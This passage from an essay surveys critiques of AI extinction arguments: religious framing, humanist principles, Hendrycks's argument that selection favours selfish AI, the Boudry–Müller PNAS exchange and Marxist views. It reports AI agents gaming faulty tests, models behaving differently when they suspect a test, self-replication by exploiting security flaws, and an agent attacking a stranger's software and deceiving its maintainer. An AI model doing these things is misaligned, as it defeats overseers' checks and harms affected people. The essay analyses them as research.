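| Intervention | God or a messiah saves the faithful | Researchers solve alignment |
| Utopia | God's kingdom | Abundance and digital immortality |

Thelot concludes that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and reads them mainly as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

The pattern fits Kurzweil better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares. In Thelot's account, the disaster is inevitable and has to happen before paradise can arrive, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can prevent it and expect nothing good to follow if it happens. They do have a paradise in mind, though. A reviewer for Arc notes that they would eventually welcome a safe superintelligence, and that they play down their transhumanism, the aim of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing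 and death.

Even a perfect resemblance to religion would not show that the prediction is false. The resemblance makes a warning less likely to be true only if false warnings have that form more often than true ones. But almost any warning of a great and avoidable danger includes someone who foresees it, a coming disaster and a way to escape. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo gives the example of the hole in the ozone layer, where scientists warned of the danger and governments cooperated to avert the worst. Petillo argues that doomsday claims have a much better record when many relevant experts support them.

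Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. So many failures are a good reason to be sceptical of a new prediction when nothing else is known about it. But they are weaker evidence against human extinction than they seem, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction to the list. One person's failed predictions are also limited evidence. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) points out that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

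A better version of the charge concerns how people arrive at their predictions. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares claims about AI with those of evangelical Christians and climate scientists, and finds them closer to the evangelicals'. Climate scientists can check their models against decades of measured temperatures, but nobody has a comparable model of a takeover by AI. Still, researchers can test some steps of the extinction argument, which they can't do with a predicted date for the Second Coming. The UK AI Security Institute ran such a test when it replayed Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project.

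A contributor to *The AI Messiah*, a discussion on the same forum, also answers the charge of religious thinking, objecting that an argument shouldn't be distrusted because people with superficially similar beliefs were wrong. Taken to an extreme, this kind of modesty would make someone 31.1% confident in Christianity because roughly that share of the world's people are Christian.

The philosopher Émile Torres offers a psychological explanation instead. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) quotes Torres's claim that belief in superintelligence came from atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that religion provides. That might explain why they wanted to believe, but it does not show whether superintelligence is coming. People have motives for disbelief too, and Wood suspects that Becker's readers enjoy scorning the very rich.

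### What humanist organisations ask for

Humanist organisations take the risk of extinction more seriously than Becker and Grba do. On 6 July 2025, humanist groups adopted Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025), which Humanists UK had drafted. Most of its ten principles concern harm that is already visible. The groups want democratic control over AI, protection against surveillance and discrimination, fair pay for artists, and training and social support for workers. They also ask governments and business leaders to fund long-term safety research and reduce "long-term risks to human survival".

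They do not ask for a halt, because they hope that AI will advance medicine and give people more free time. They also do not explain how governments should enforce the principles, some of which are very broad. The first requires that humans always make the decisions that "deeply affect people's lives". Taken strictly, this would stop a driverless car from deciding when to brake.

After a debate in the House of Lords in June 2026, Humanists UK sent the declaration to the responsible minister, Baroness Lloyd, and asked the government to consider it in any regulation of AI. During the debate, Lloyd defended the government's policy of adapting its rules to each context, according to Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that humanists, Anglicans and Catholics broadly agreed.

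### Remainder humanism

Some religious critics think this agreement hides a weakness in the humanist position. In The Atlantic's *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (2026), Tyler Austin Harper argues that secular critics focus on harms they can measure, such as pollution, bias and lost jobs. Even if governments fixed all of these, companies would still sell digital girlfriends to the heartsick and robot companions to the old. Harper, who describes himself as a not especially observant Presbyterian, can find no word for this except "sin".

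Harper draws on *The Desecration of Man* by Carl Trueman, a Presbyterian theologian who asks whether the word "dehumanized" can mean anything if human nature is "an empty cipher". On this view, people can recognise an attack on humanity only if they know what a human being is. Christians can answer that humans bear God's image, which no machine can take from them by becoming more capable. Harper thinks critics don't have to become religious, but they do have to believe in some universal human nature. Humanists International gives him some support. In a statement on AI, it says it is interested in both the question of what it means to be human and the practical effects on people's wellbeing, and it places the practical concern at the heart of the declaration.

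Harper calls the secular failing he has in mind "remainder humanism", a term he borrows from Leif Weatherby, a New York University professor who wrote *Language Machines* (2025). A remainder humanist defines human beings by whatever machines cannot yet do. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby sums up the attitude as "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". When chatbots began to write fluently, for instance, the linguist Emily Bender located the essence of language in the speaker's intention, and Noam Chomsky in thought. Each new machine ability leaves the remainder humanist with less to defend. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* recounts how the organisers of a French literary prize dropped an acclaimed novel in 2026 amid accusations that AI had written much of it. This would have alarmed anyone who thought that only humans could write admired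 novels.

Weatherby wants scholars to study language as a system of signs that both people and machines can use. Unlike Harper, he does not propose religion as the cure. He counts Yudkowsky's followers among the remainder humanists because they assume that machines will surpass people at everything, then ask how people can survive in the small space left over.

The charge is fair against anyone who bases human worth on being the best at something. Believers can make this mistake too, since some theologians have located the image of God in human reason, but humanists can avoid it. An essay in Interalia Magazine's *Humanism After the Algorithm* argues that humanism need not defend human uniqueness and should ask how to preserve human values when people share intelligence with machines. Epstein has long warned gifted students against believing that their whole worth lies in what they achieve.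 For him, a good life consists largely of caring for others, enjoying their company and accepting death, all of which people can still do if a machine writes better novels.

Humanists can therefore ground human worth in the capacity to suffer, to choose or to care. Pain is bad for the person who feels it, however intelligent machines become. But these capacities do not cover exactly the same beings. A newborn baby can suffer but cannot make considered choices, and a person who has permanently lost consciousness can do neither. The image of God has the advantage of covering every human being, but it can persuade only people who already accept the doctrine. A humanist who relies on suffering would also have to protect a machine that could suffer. Some humanists would accept this, while a Christian who reserves the image of God for humans could refuse.

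Harper's digital girlfriend shows why the choice between these grounds matters. If the user is happy and has chosen freely, a humanist who cares only about suffering and choice has little to object to. One who thinks people need to care for others and be cared for can say the user is missing something important, even if he never notices.

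## The Darwinian argument that competition will favour selfish AI

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the danger to training, which may give a machine goals that nobody chose. A Darwinian critic would worry even if most developers got training right. On this view, competition determines which AI systems people copy and keep, and it may favour systems that gain influence at human expense.

The idea is almost as old as the theory of evolution. *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859, and the English writer Samuel Butler got a copy soon after he emigrated to New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius". Butler traced the descent of the machines of his day from the lever and the pulley. He predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that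 people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would bring this about themselves by improving machines and coming to depend on them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note that many early predictions of this kind treated evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step. They credit Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, with a more rigorous version of the argument.

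### Hendrycks on selection and selfishness

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to languages, web browsers or AI systems.

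AI easily meets all three conditions. Companies build many different models, and users adapt them to their own purposes. Engineers reuse the designs and training data of successful models in later ones. Hendrycks also counts imitation, so an agent that copies another's behaviour helps pass it on. Successful systems spread because customers buy them and competitors copy them.

Meeting the conditions shows that some traits will become more common, but not which ones. Hendrycks expects harmful traits to spread because competition punishes restraint. Suppose most companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and one tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. If that is sometimes profitable, the less scrupulous company earns more, and its rivals have to copy it or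 lose business. Human oversight may disappear in a similar way. A company whose advertising agent has gone a year without a serious mistake can save money by no longer checking its work.

Armies face a harsher version of this pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they give AI more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They may well accept that risk, although both sides would be safer if neither did.

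Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an AI system spread at the expense of people, whether or not the system has any intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. This helps genes for the behaviour spread, even though the lions know nothing about genes.

This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies the word to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that competition favours selfish AI, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming, since the definition would cover a spreadsheet that put bookkeepers out of work. A catastrophe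 requires something worse, such as AI that deceives people or resists being switched off. Hendrycks expects this mainly because a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. A system could become hard to switch off simply because it runs a hospital's records or a city's power supply.

Natural selection also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. One cause is that animals return favours, but people may have little to offer an AI system far more capable than they are. Another is that animals help their relatives. In the standard formula, selection favours an act of help when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the two animals are, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between a person and an AI system, *r* is roughly zero, so even a large benefit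 would not be enough. Between two copies of the same AI system, *r* could be close to one, which would favour AI systems that help each other and leave people out.

A Darwinian view of AI does not have to be pessimistic. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also expects humans to lose their place as "the crown of creation" but finds this acceptable because the universe is moving towards greater complexity. Hendrycks replies that such thinkers confuse what evolution favours with what is good. Evolution also gave people a tendency to distrust strangers, which is not good just because it evolved.

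### A variant that starts at 1%

The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that people who warn of AI catastrophe, unlike climate scientists, seldom put their argument into a formal model. For the Darwinian argument, a simple model of selection is easy to write down.

Suppose 1% of AI agents have a trait that leads people to copy them 10% more often than the rest in each round. The ratio of agents with the trait to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so after *n* rounds it is 1.1ⁿ/99. This reaches 1 when *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.2, so agents with the trait are in the majority after 49 rounds. If each round is a weekly update by developers, that takes less than a year.

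If developers also find and remove 15% of the carriers in each round, the ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 each time. This is below 1, so the trait dies out. After 49 rounds, about 0.04% of agents still have it. To stop the trait from spreading, developers have to remove at least 9.1% of the carriers each round (1 − 1/1.1).

The result changes again if one carrier in a thousand differs in a way that the tests always miss. This hidden group starts as 0.001% of all agents, but it still grows by 10% a round relative to ordinary agents. After 121 rounds it makes up more than half of all agents, even though the tests work on every other carrier.

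Hendrycks bases his argument on a more general formula, the Price equation. When copies inherit a trait exactly, its average level changes by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each agent leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance measures how far agents with more of the trait leave more copies. In the first round of the example without removals, the change is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 1.001, or about 0.001, so the carriers' share rises from 1% to 1.1%.

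The equation holds for any population, and this generality weakens it as an answer to Cowen. It shows how fast a trait will spread if people copy its carriers more often, but not whether people will copy deceptive AI more often than honest AI. Someone would have to measure that, as well as how much deception the tests catch. Hendrycks and his critics disagree largely about which version of the example the AI industry resembles.

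### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich, writing in Philosophical Studies, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but think little follows from this. Populations that meet these minimum conditions can still be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares populations along several dimensions. In a clear case of natural selection, individuals copy themselves accurately but with occasional small mutations, inherit their traits from one or two parents, and succeed or fail because of those traits. An empire that grows while its neighbours shrink is a marginal case, because empires do not clearly reproduce.

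AI development differs from the clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so improvements can spread between rival systems as well as from one generation to the next. Engineers may replace an old design altogether instead of changing it in small steps. Above all, they can partly foresee what a change will do, whereas mutations arise regardless of their effects. Hendrycks does not make clear whether the variation among AI systems will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate design.

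Not all of these differences make AI safer. When companies borrow from each other, they may interrupt the slow build-up of traits within one line of descent, but they can also spread a harmful trait faster. Antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly partly because bacteria swap genes in a similar way.

Boudry and Friederich's strongest point is that people do the selecting. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding from the tamer animals. The competition was ruthless, since most animals left no descendants, but it favoured gentleness. AI companies, their customers and regulators also want obedient, helpful systems, so fierce competition between companies could make AI tamer. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies.

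Hendrycks also uses aviation as an example. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years, under a regulator that approves each new aircraft design. But he repeats the saying that aviation rules "are written in blood", because regulators learned from crashes. So Boudry and Friederich's comparison works best if AI failures are visible and small enough to learn from, which Kraus expects but Yudkowsky and Soares do not.

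Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could produce AI systems that resist every attempt to control them if those systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich also leave aside Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. That argument does not depend on natural selection, so it would be unaffected even if Hendrycks were completely wrong.

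### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

Critics of Boudry and Friederich replied in *Evolvable AI*, published on 20 April 2026 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), a leading American journal. The paper is by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and by Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and choose what to select for, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it.

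Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses examples from Müller and colleagues. In Tierra, an experiment in digital evolution, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved without anyone designing them. Tierra was a sealed environment, but Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving towards an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents are picked.

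Müller and colleagues object mainly that AI differs from livestock. Farmers have bred animals for traits that do not affect human control over them, such as the taste of their milk. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, explains that this may erode the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that engineers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose moves on a board, whereas the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident had internet access, and the hacking skill that the testers wanted to measure also made them dangerous to strangers. Boudry is right that ability does not create a motive to dominate, but it makes any bad motive or careless instruction more dangerous.

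The two sides also disagree about what happens after a company releases a model that anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues point out that some users will select for addictive content or the ability to evade filters, even if the company selected for docility. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of people who bred dogs for many different traits. He likens someone who breeds a manipulative AI system to a tobacco company that designs a more addictive cigarette, and concludes that the harm comes from human intentions. Tracing the harm to human intentions matters for the law because it identifies someone to hold responsible. It matters less for how far the trait spreads, since the same amount of copying spreads it equally far whatever the copiers' motives.

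PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticisms with an answer, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even careful breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This comparison overlooks that an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Hendrycks compared this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software lowered their emissions only during official tests. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's newer models, which attacked less in AISI's simulations but more often suspected a test.

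Boudry also denies that current models deceive people in the biological sense. An animal that deceives others leaves more offspring, but a language model gains nothing for itself, and companies retrain models they catch misleading people. Boudry thinks apparent deception is mostly a model continuing a story in the style of its training text. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. Their point is stronger as a warning about harm than as evidence of evolution, because a model with no interests of its own can still mislead a software maintainer by inventing a false identity.

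Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the danger is close. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security flaws in other computers. Müller and colleagues concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive for many generations while people tried to delete them.

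If this did happen, deleting the copies could make matters worse. Müller and colleagues compare it to antibiotics, which kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, as the hidden group does in the worked example. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate, but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. People have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote, he mentions one exception, the large mammals that prehistoric humans drove to extinction. This is the most worrying precedent, because the humans were far more intelligent than the mammals. Boudry replies that people, unlike those mammals, would be protected by tame AI competing with the feral AI.

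### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Researchers can test whether tame AI agents stay tame among agents that misbehave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer on the faulty test's input.

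Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. How often agents cheated depended heavily on what they saw in the record.

| What the record showed | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
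| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But even rejected cheats did harm, perhaps because other agents could still learn from the record how to copy them.

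Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In one experiment, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not see it.

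Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether anyone had accepted it. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

This imitation is a weak form of selection by Hendrycks's definition, because agents used different methods, copied them from one another, and copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones. But only the method spread, since every model's weights stayed fixed and the experiments did not make more copies of the agents that cheated.

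The cheating also did not last, as it would need to for selection to build on it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of agents that started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The habit could become more permanent if developers trained new models on work that contained accepted cheats, but Vaid did not test this.

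The experiments are a more direct challenge to the idea of domestication. People wrote a rule against cheating, but an automatic check rewarded cheating by mistake, and most agents did what the check rewarded. Breeders get the behaviour they reward, which may not be the behaviour they want. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Differences in training may explain this. If so, developers can breed agents that resist bad examples, provided they and their customers care enough.

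### Selection among institutions

Boudry's argument also assumes that people will remain the breeders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this. Governments, businesses and cultures serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

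Competition drives this process too. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that uses cheaper and faster AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. Losses in one area can lead to losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying against laws that would protect workers.

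By Godfrey-Smith's standards this is marginal selection, since governments seldom die and do not have offspring. But the argument only requires that institutions which depend on people lose ground to those that do not. A better objection is that people start out with the votes and ownership of the companies, and could use obedient AI to defend their interests. They would have to act while they still had that power, and against the short-term interests of any company or country that hoped to get ahead. Ted Kaczynski applied similar reasoning to whole societies and concluded that people should end technological society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues want institutions that keep people influential.

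### How to change what competition rewards

Hendrycks also stops short of rejecting the technology. He proposes several imperfect safeguards, hoping that each will catch some of what the others miss. Developers could have an AI system simulate a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate program that blocks immoral actions. AI systems could cooperate to restrain any that sought power, and governments could regulate AI as they regulate aircraft and agree on limits by treaty.

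Hendrycks acknowledges weaknesses in these ideas. For example, cooperating AI systems might turn against people, and honesty offers little protection if a system deceives itself. An AI system that believed a dangerous plan was safe could report its beliefs truthfully and still cause a disaster. Mythos 5's motivated reasoning in the July incident supports this worry, but does not show that competition between AI systems causes self-deception.

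Vaid's results suggest easier measures. Developers could accept code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and let honest agents warn the others early. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. The timing of the warnings mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

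Müller and colleagues think governments should ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, and Boudry agrees despite his differences with them. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this principle has encouraged opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, and that this opposition has led to many deaths and much ill health, but he is open to an exception for true catastrophes.

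A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would not cover systems that gain the ability gradually after release. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when an AI system's capacity to evolve is great enough to require controls. They want an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the model and the whole system around it. To apply the worked example to a real system, the assessment would have to estimate how much more often people or machines copy a harmful variant and what share of its copies the tests miss.

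## Marxist critics: AI as a weapon of capital, and fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Marxists share the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that businesses will have less reason to serve people once AI can do people's work, but they trace the danger to private ownership. A company that owns machines and sells what they produce has a reason to replace workers even if its AI does exactly what the company wants. Marxists disagree about how powerful AI will become. Some expect it to let the owners of capital do without human beings. Others think that people who fear an all-powerful machine are attributing the features of capitalism to a computer.

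### Marx on machinery

Karl Marx held that only human labour creates new value. If a worker produces enough in the first four hours of an eight-hour day to cover the day's wage, the value produced in the other four is surplus value. The employer keeps this surplus value, and it is the source of profit. In this theory, a machine only passes on the value of the labour that went into building it. Employers still want machines because machines make goods cheaper, which makes workers cheaper to support and leaves more of the day for surplus value. Pasquinelli, a philosopher who studies the history of AI, draws on this account for a theory of automation since the industrial revolution.

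In the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in notebooks from 1857 and 1858, Marx imagines production that depends mostly on scientific knowledge built into machinery. He calls this knowledge the "general intellect". It comes from society as a whole but belongs to whoever owns the machines, and workers become bystanders. Automation could then give everyone more free time, but owners need surplus labour for their profits, so they use the machines to keep people working. Language models fit this description well, since companies build them from the writing of millions of people and then own the result.

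### Why profit falls in Marx's theory

Marx thought automation would eventually undermine profit. If a firm spends 60 a year on machines and materials and 40 on wages, and its workers produce as much surplus value as they receive in wages, it makes a profit of 40, a 40% rate of profit. In his account, this rate falls as machines replace workers throughout the economy.

| Machines and materials | Wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
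|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Employers cannot make up the difference by cutting the remaining workers' wages. In the first row, the workers add 80 in new value and receive half of it in wages. In the second, a quarter as much labour adds 20. Even if the firm paid these workers nothing, it would make 20 on an outlay of 90, a profit of 22%.

Each firm automates anyway because the first to do so gains an advantage. Suppose a firm spends 100 a year to make 100 chairs and sells them for 1.40 each, which brings in 140. A competitor automates and gets 120 chairs from the same outlay. While the old price lasts, it takes in 168, a profit of 68%. Then other firms copy it, and on Marx's theory the price falls to the value of an automated chair, which is 110/120, or about 0.92. The automated firms now make 10%. A firm that kept the old method would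 take in only 92 and lose money, so it has to automate too.

Most economists reject the labour theory of value and therefore this result. They think prices depend on scarcity and what buyers will pay. Wine that matures in a cellar for 20 years, for example, becomes more expensive although nobody works on it. Industries that use a lot of machinery also don't reliably earn lower profits than industries that use a lot of labour. Marx knew this, and argued that competition spreads surplus value across industries until each earns an average return. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk objected in 1896 that Marx had thereby given up the claim that labour governs prices.

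Two mathematical objections bear on AI. In 1898, the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev showed that an economy run entirely by machines could still make a profit. If ten robots can build twelve robots before they wear out, their owner is 20% richer without employing anyone. In 1961, the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if firms adopt only methods that lower their costs at current prices, and workers' wages buy no more than before, the general rate of profit cannot fall. In the chair example, the price of chairs drops by about a third while machine prices and wages stay the same. If automation lowered machine prices and workers' living costs by the same proportion, firms would keep the whole 68%.

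A Marxist can reply that Dmitriev's robots are wealth rather than value, and that a capitalist economy also needs customers with incomes. But owners could sell to one another. The critics' conclusion is worse for workers than Marx's, because it implies that capitalism can finish replacing people and still make profits, whereas in Marx's theory doing so would destroy those profits.

### *Inhuman Power* and the surplus worker

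In *Inhuman Power*, media scholars Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) consider what would happen if capital no longer needed people. They argue that AI, on its current course, is an "ultimate weapon for capital" and that only a communist revolution can prevent the outcome they fear.

Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, explains that the book criticises two groups on the left. One plays down automation by pointing to the poorly paid people who clean data and check results behind the scenes. The other, the left accelerationists, hopes to take over automation and use it to free everyone from work. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues accept that employers use talk of robots to intimidate workers, but think the first group underestimates the technology and the second underestimates how far capitalism has shaped it.

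Their central idea comes from Marx's "general conditions of production", the shared infrastructure that every business relies on, such as railways in the nineteenth century. If AI became infrastructure of this kind, firms would have no more choice about using it than they now have about using electricity. The aim of AI development, they write, is automation "giving capital unprecedented independence from labour". Since AI needs huge amounts of data and computing power, a few very large companies would own the infrastructure that everyone else depended on.

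In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview with Justie, Dyer-Witheford calls the loss of work a "slow tsunami". He expects one industry after another to cut jobs, often during recessions, with intermediate stages such as truck drivers riding along in convoys of automated trucks. He thinks many people will still find work, but they will be insecure and easy to replace. "The issue is perhaps not so much joblessness as powerlessness," he says. Workers can bargain because they can stop production, but a strike does little harm to an employer whose software can carry on without them.

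Dyer-Witheford compares this to the birth of capitalism in reverse. Landowners once drove peasants off the land, and factories took them in as workers. Now capital may push the workers out again "over centuries". That timescale makes the prediction hard to test. Some AI researchers, by contrast, expect machines to match human experts within years.

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) gives a small example of powerlessness without job loss. The reviewer's friend, a software engineer, has come to dread the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" He still has his job, but he feels interchangeable and minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, though he does not mind that Claude solves the problem.

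### Could an AI sell its labour?

*Inhuman Power* considers whether a machine could become a worker in Marx's sense. Marx thought only humans could labour, because a bee builds its cells by instinct, while an architect plans a building in advance and can learn to design a different one. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the book, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues challenge this distinction. A program that only plays the board game Go does not labour, however inventive its moves, because it cannot do anything else. But an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task about as well as a person, might have the flexibility that Marx thought only humans had.

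An AGI with this flexibility would still not automatically create value. An ox also works, but a farmer buys it as he would buy a plough. For Marx, value depends on a social arrangement in which workers are free in two senses. They can sell their labour because they own themselves, and they have to sell it because they own little else. A company that bought an AGI would own it outright, so the AGI would count as machinery. To become a worker, it would need the legal right to make contracts, and it would have to buy its own electricity and computing power, for which it would need a wage.

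This has an odd consequence in the profit example. Suppose a firm spends 90 on machines and materials and 10 on electricity for an AGI it owns. Under Marx's theory, the firm makes no surplus value. If the law freed the AGI, and the firm paid it a wage of 10 that the AGI spent on the same electricity, the firm could make 10 in surplus value from the same machine doing the same work. An opponent of the labour theory would call this absurd. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues could answer that value was always a fact about how society organises work, and that slavery and wage labour differ in the same way.

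*Inhuman Power* argues that if AGIs could work for wages and buy what they needed, capitalism could continue without people, with machines as both workers and customers. Humanity would then be "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". Yudkowsky and Soares also expect machines to displace humanity, but they attribute this to a machine's unintended goal, whereas in *Inhuman Power* it can happen even when machines do exactly what the market demands.

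### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer's *Why We Fear AI* (2025) treats stories about superintelligence mainly as evidence about the people who tell them. Its argument starts with fossil fuels. An oil well, as technology, can extract oil, but as capital it must, because its owners need a profit. A chief executive who left the oil in the ground would soon lose the job to someone who would pump it. Blix and Glimmer call this pressure a "will without a willer" because the whole system pushes in one direction and nobody in it is free to choose another.

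People find it hard to imagine a system with nobody in charge, so they look for somebody who is. Blix and Glimmer see a similar habit in how people use chatbots. Drawing on Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, they note that readers cannot help supposing there is a mind behind fluent text. When a machine that exists to make money starts to talk, people combine the two mistakes and imagine that it has a mind that wants endless growth.

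Blix and Glimmer's main example is the paperclip thought experiment, in which engineers give a superintelligence the single aim of making paper clips and it turns the whole Earth into paper clips. They point out that "More is always better" is already the rule in corporate boardrooms. On their reading, the story accurately describes production for limitless profit but attributes the harm to the tool's intelligence.

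John Bellamy Foster, editor of the American socialist magazine Monthly Review, makes a related argument in *The Fetishism of AI*, published there in May 2026. Fetishism is Marx's term for mistaking a relation between people for a power of a thing. Someone who says that AI will take people's jobs, for example, credits software with a decision that employers make. Foster draws on the researcher Kate Crawford, who calls utopian and dystopian visions of AI "metaphysical twins" because both treat the technology as an independent force.

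Foster tries to demystify AI by describing the labour and money behind it. Its supply chain includes cobalt miners in Congo who earn a dollar or two a day, and workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of child abuse and rape for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta planned to spend $650 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $150 billion in 2022. Kirk, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, likewise argues that people treat AI as "autonomous, intelligent, and self-generating" although it depends on human labour.

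*Inhuman Power* criticises a position close to this one for playing down the technology. AI's dependence on human labour today is weak evidence of how much it will need later. Foster also repeats Crawford's warning of "model collapse", in which models get worse as they learn from more text written by other models. So far models have improved instead, as METR's measurements of AI agents show.

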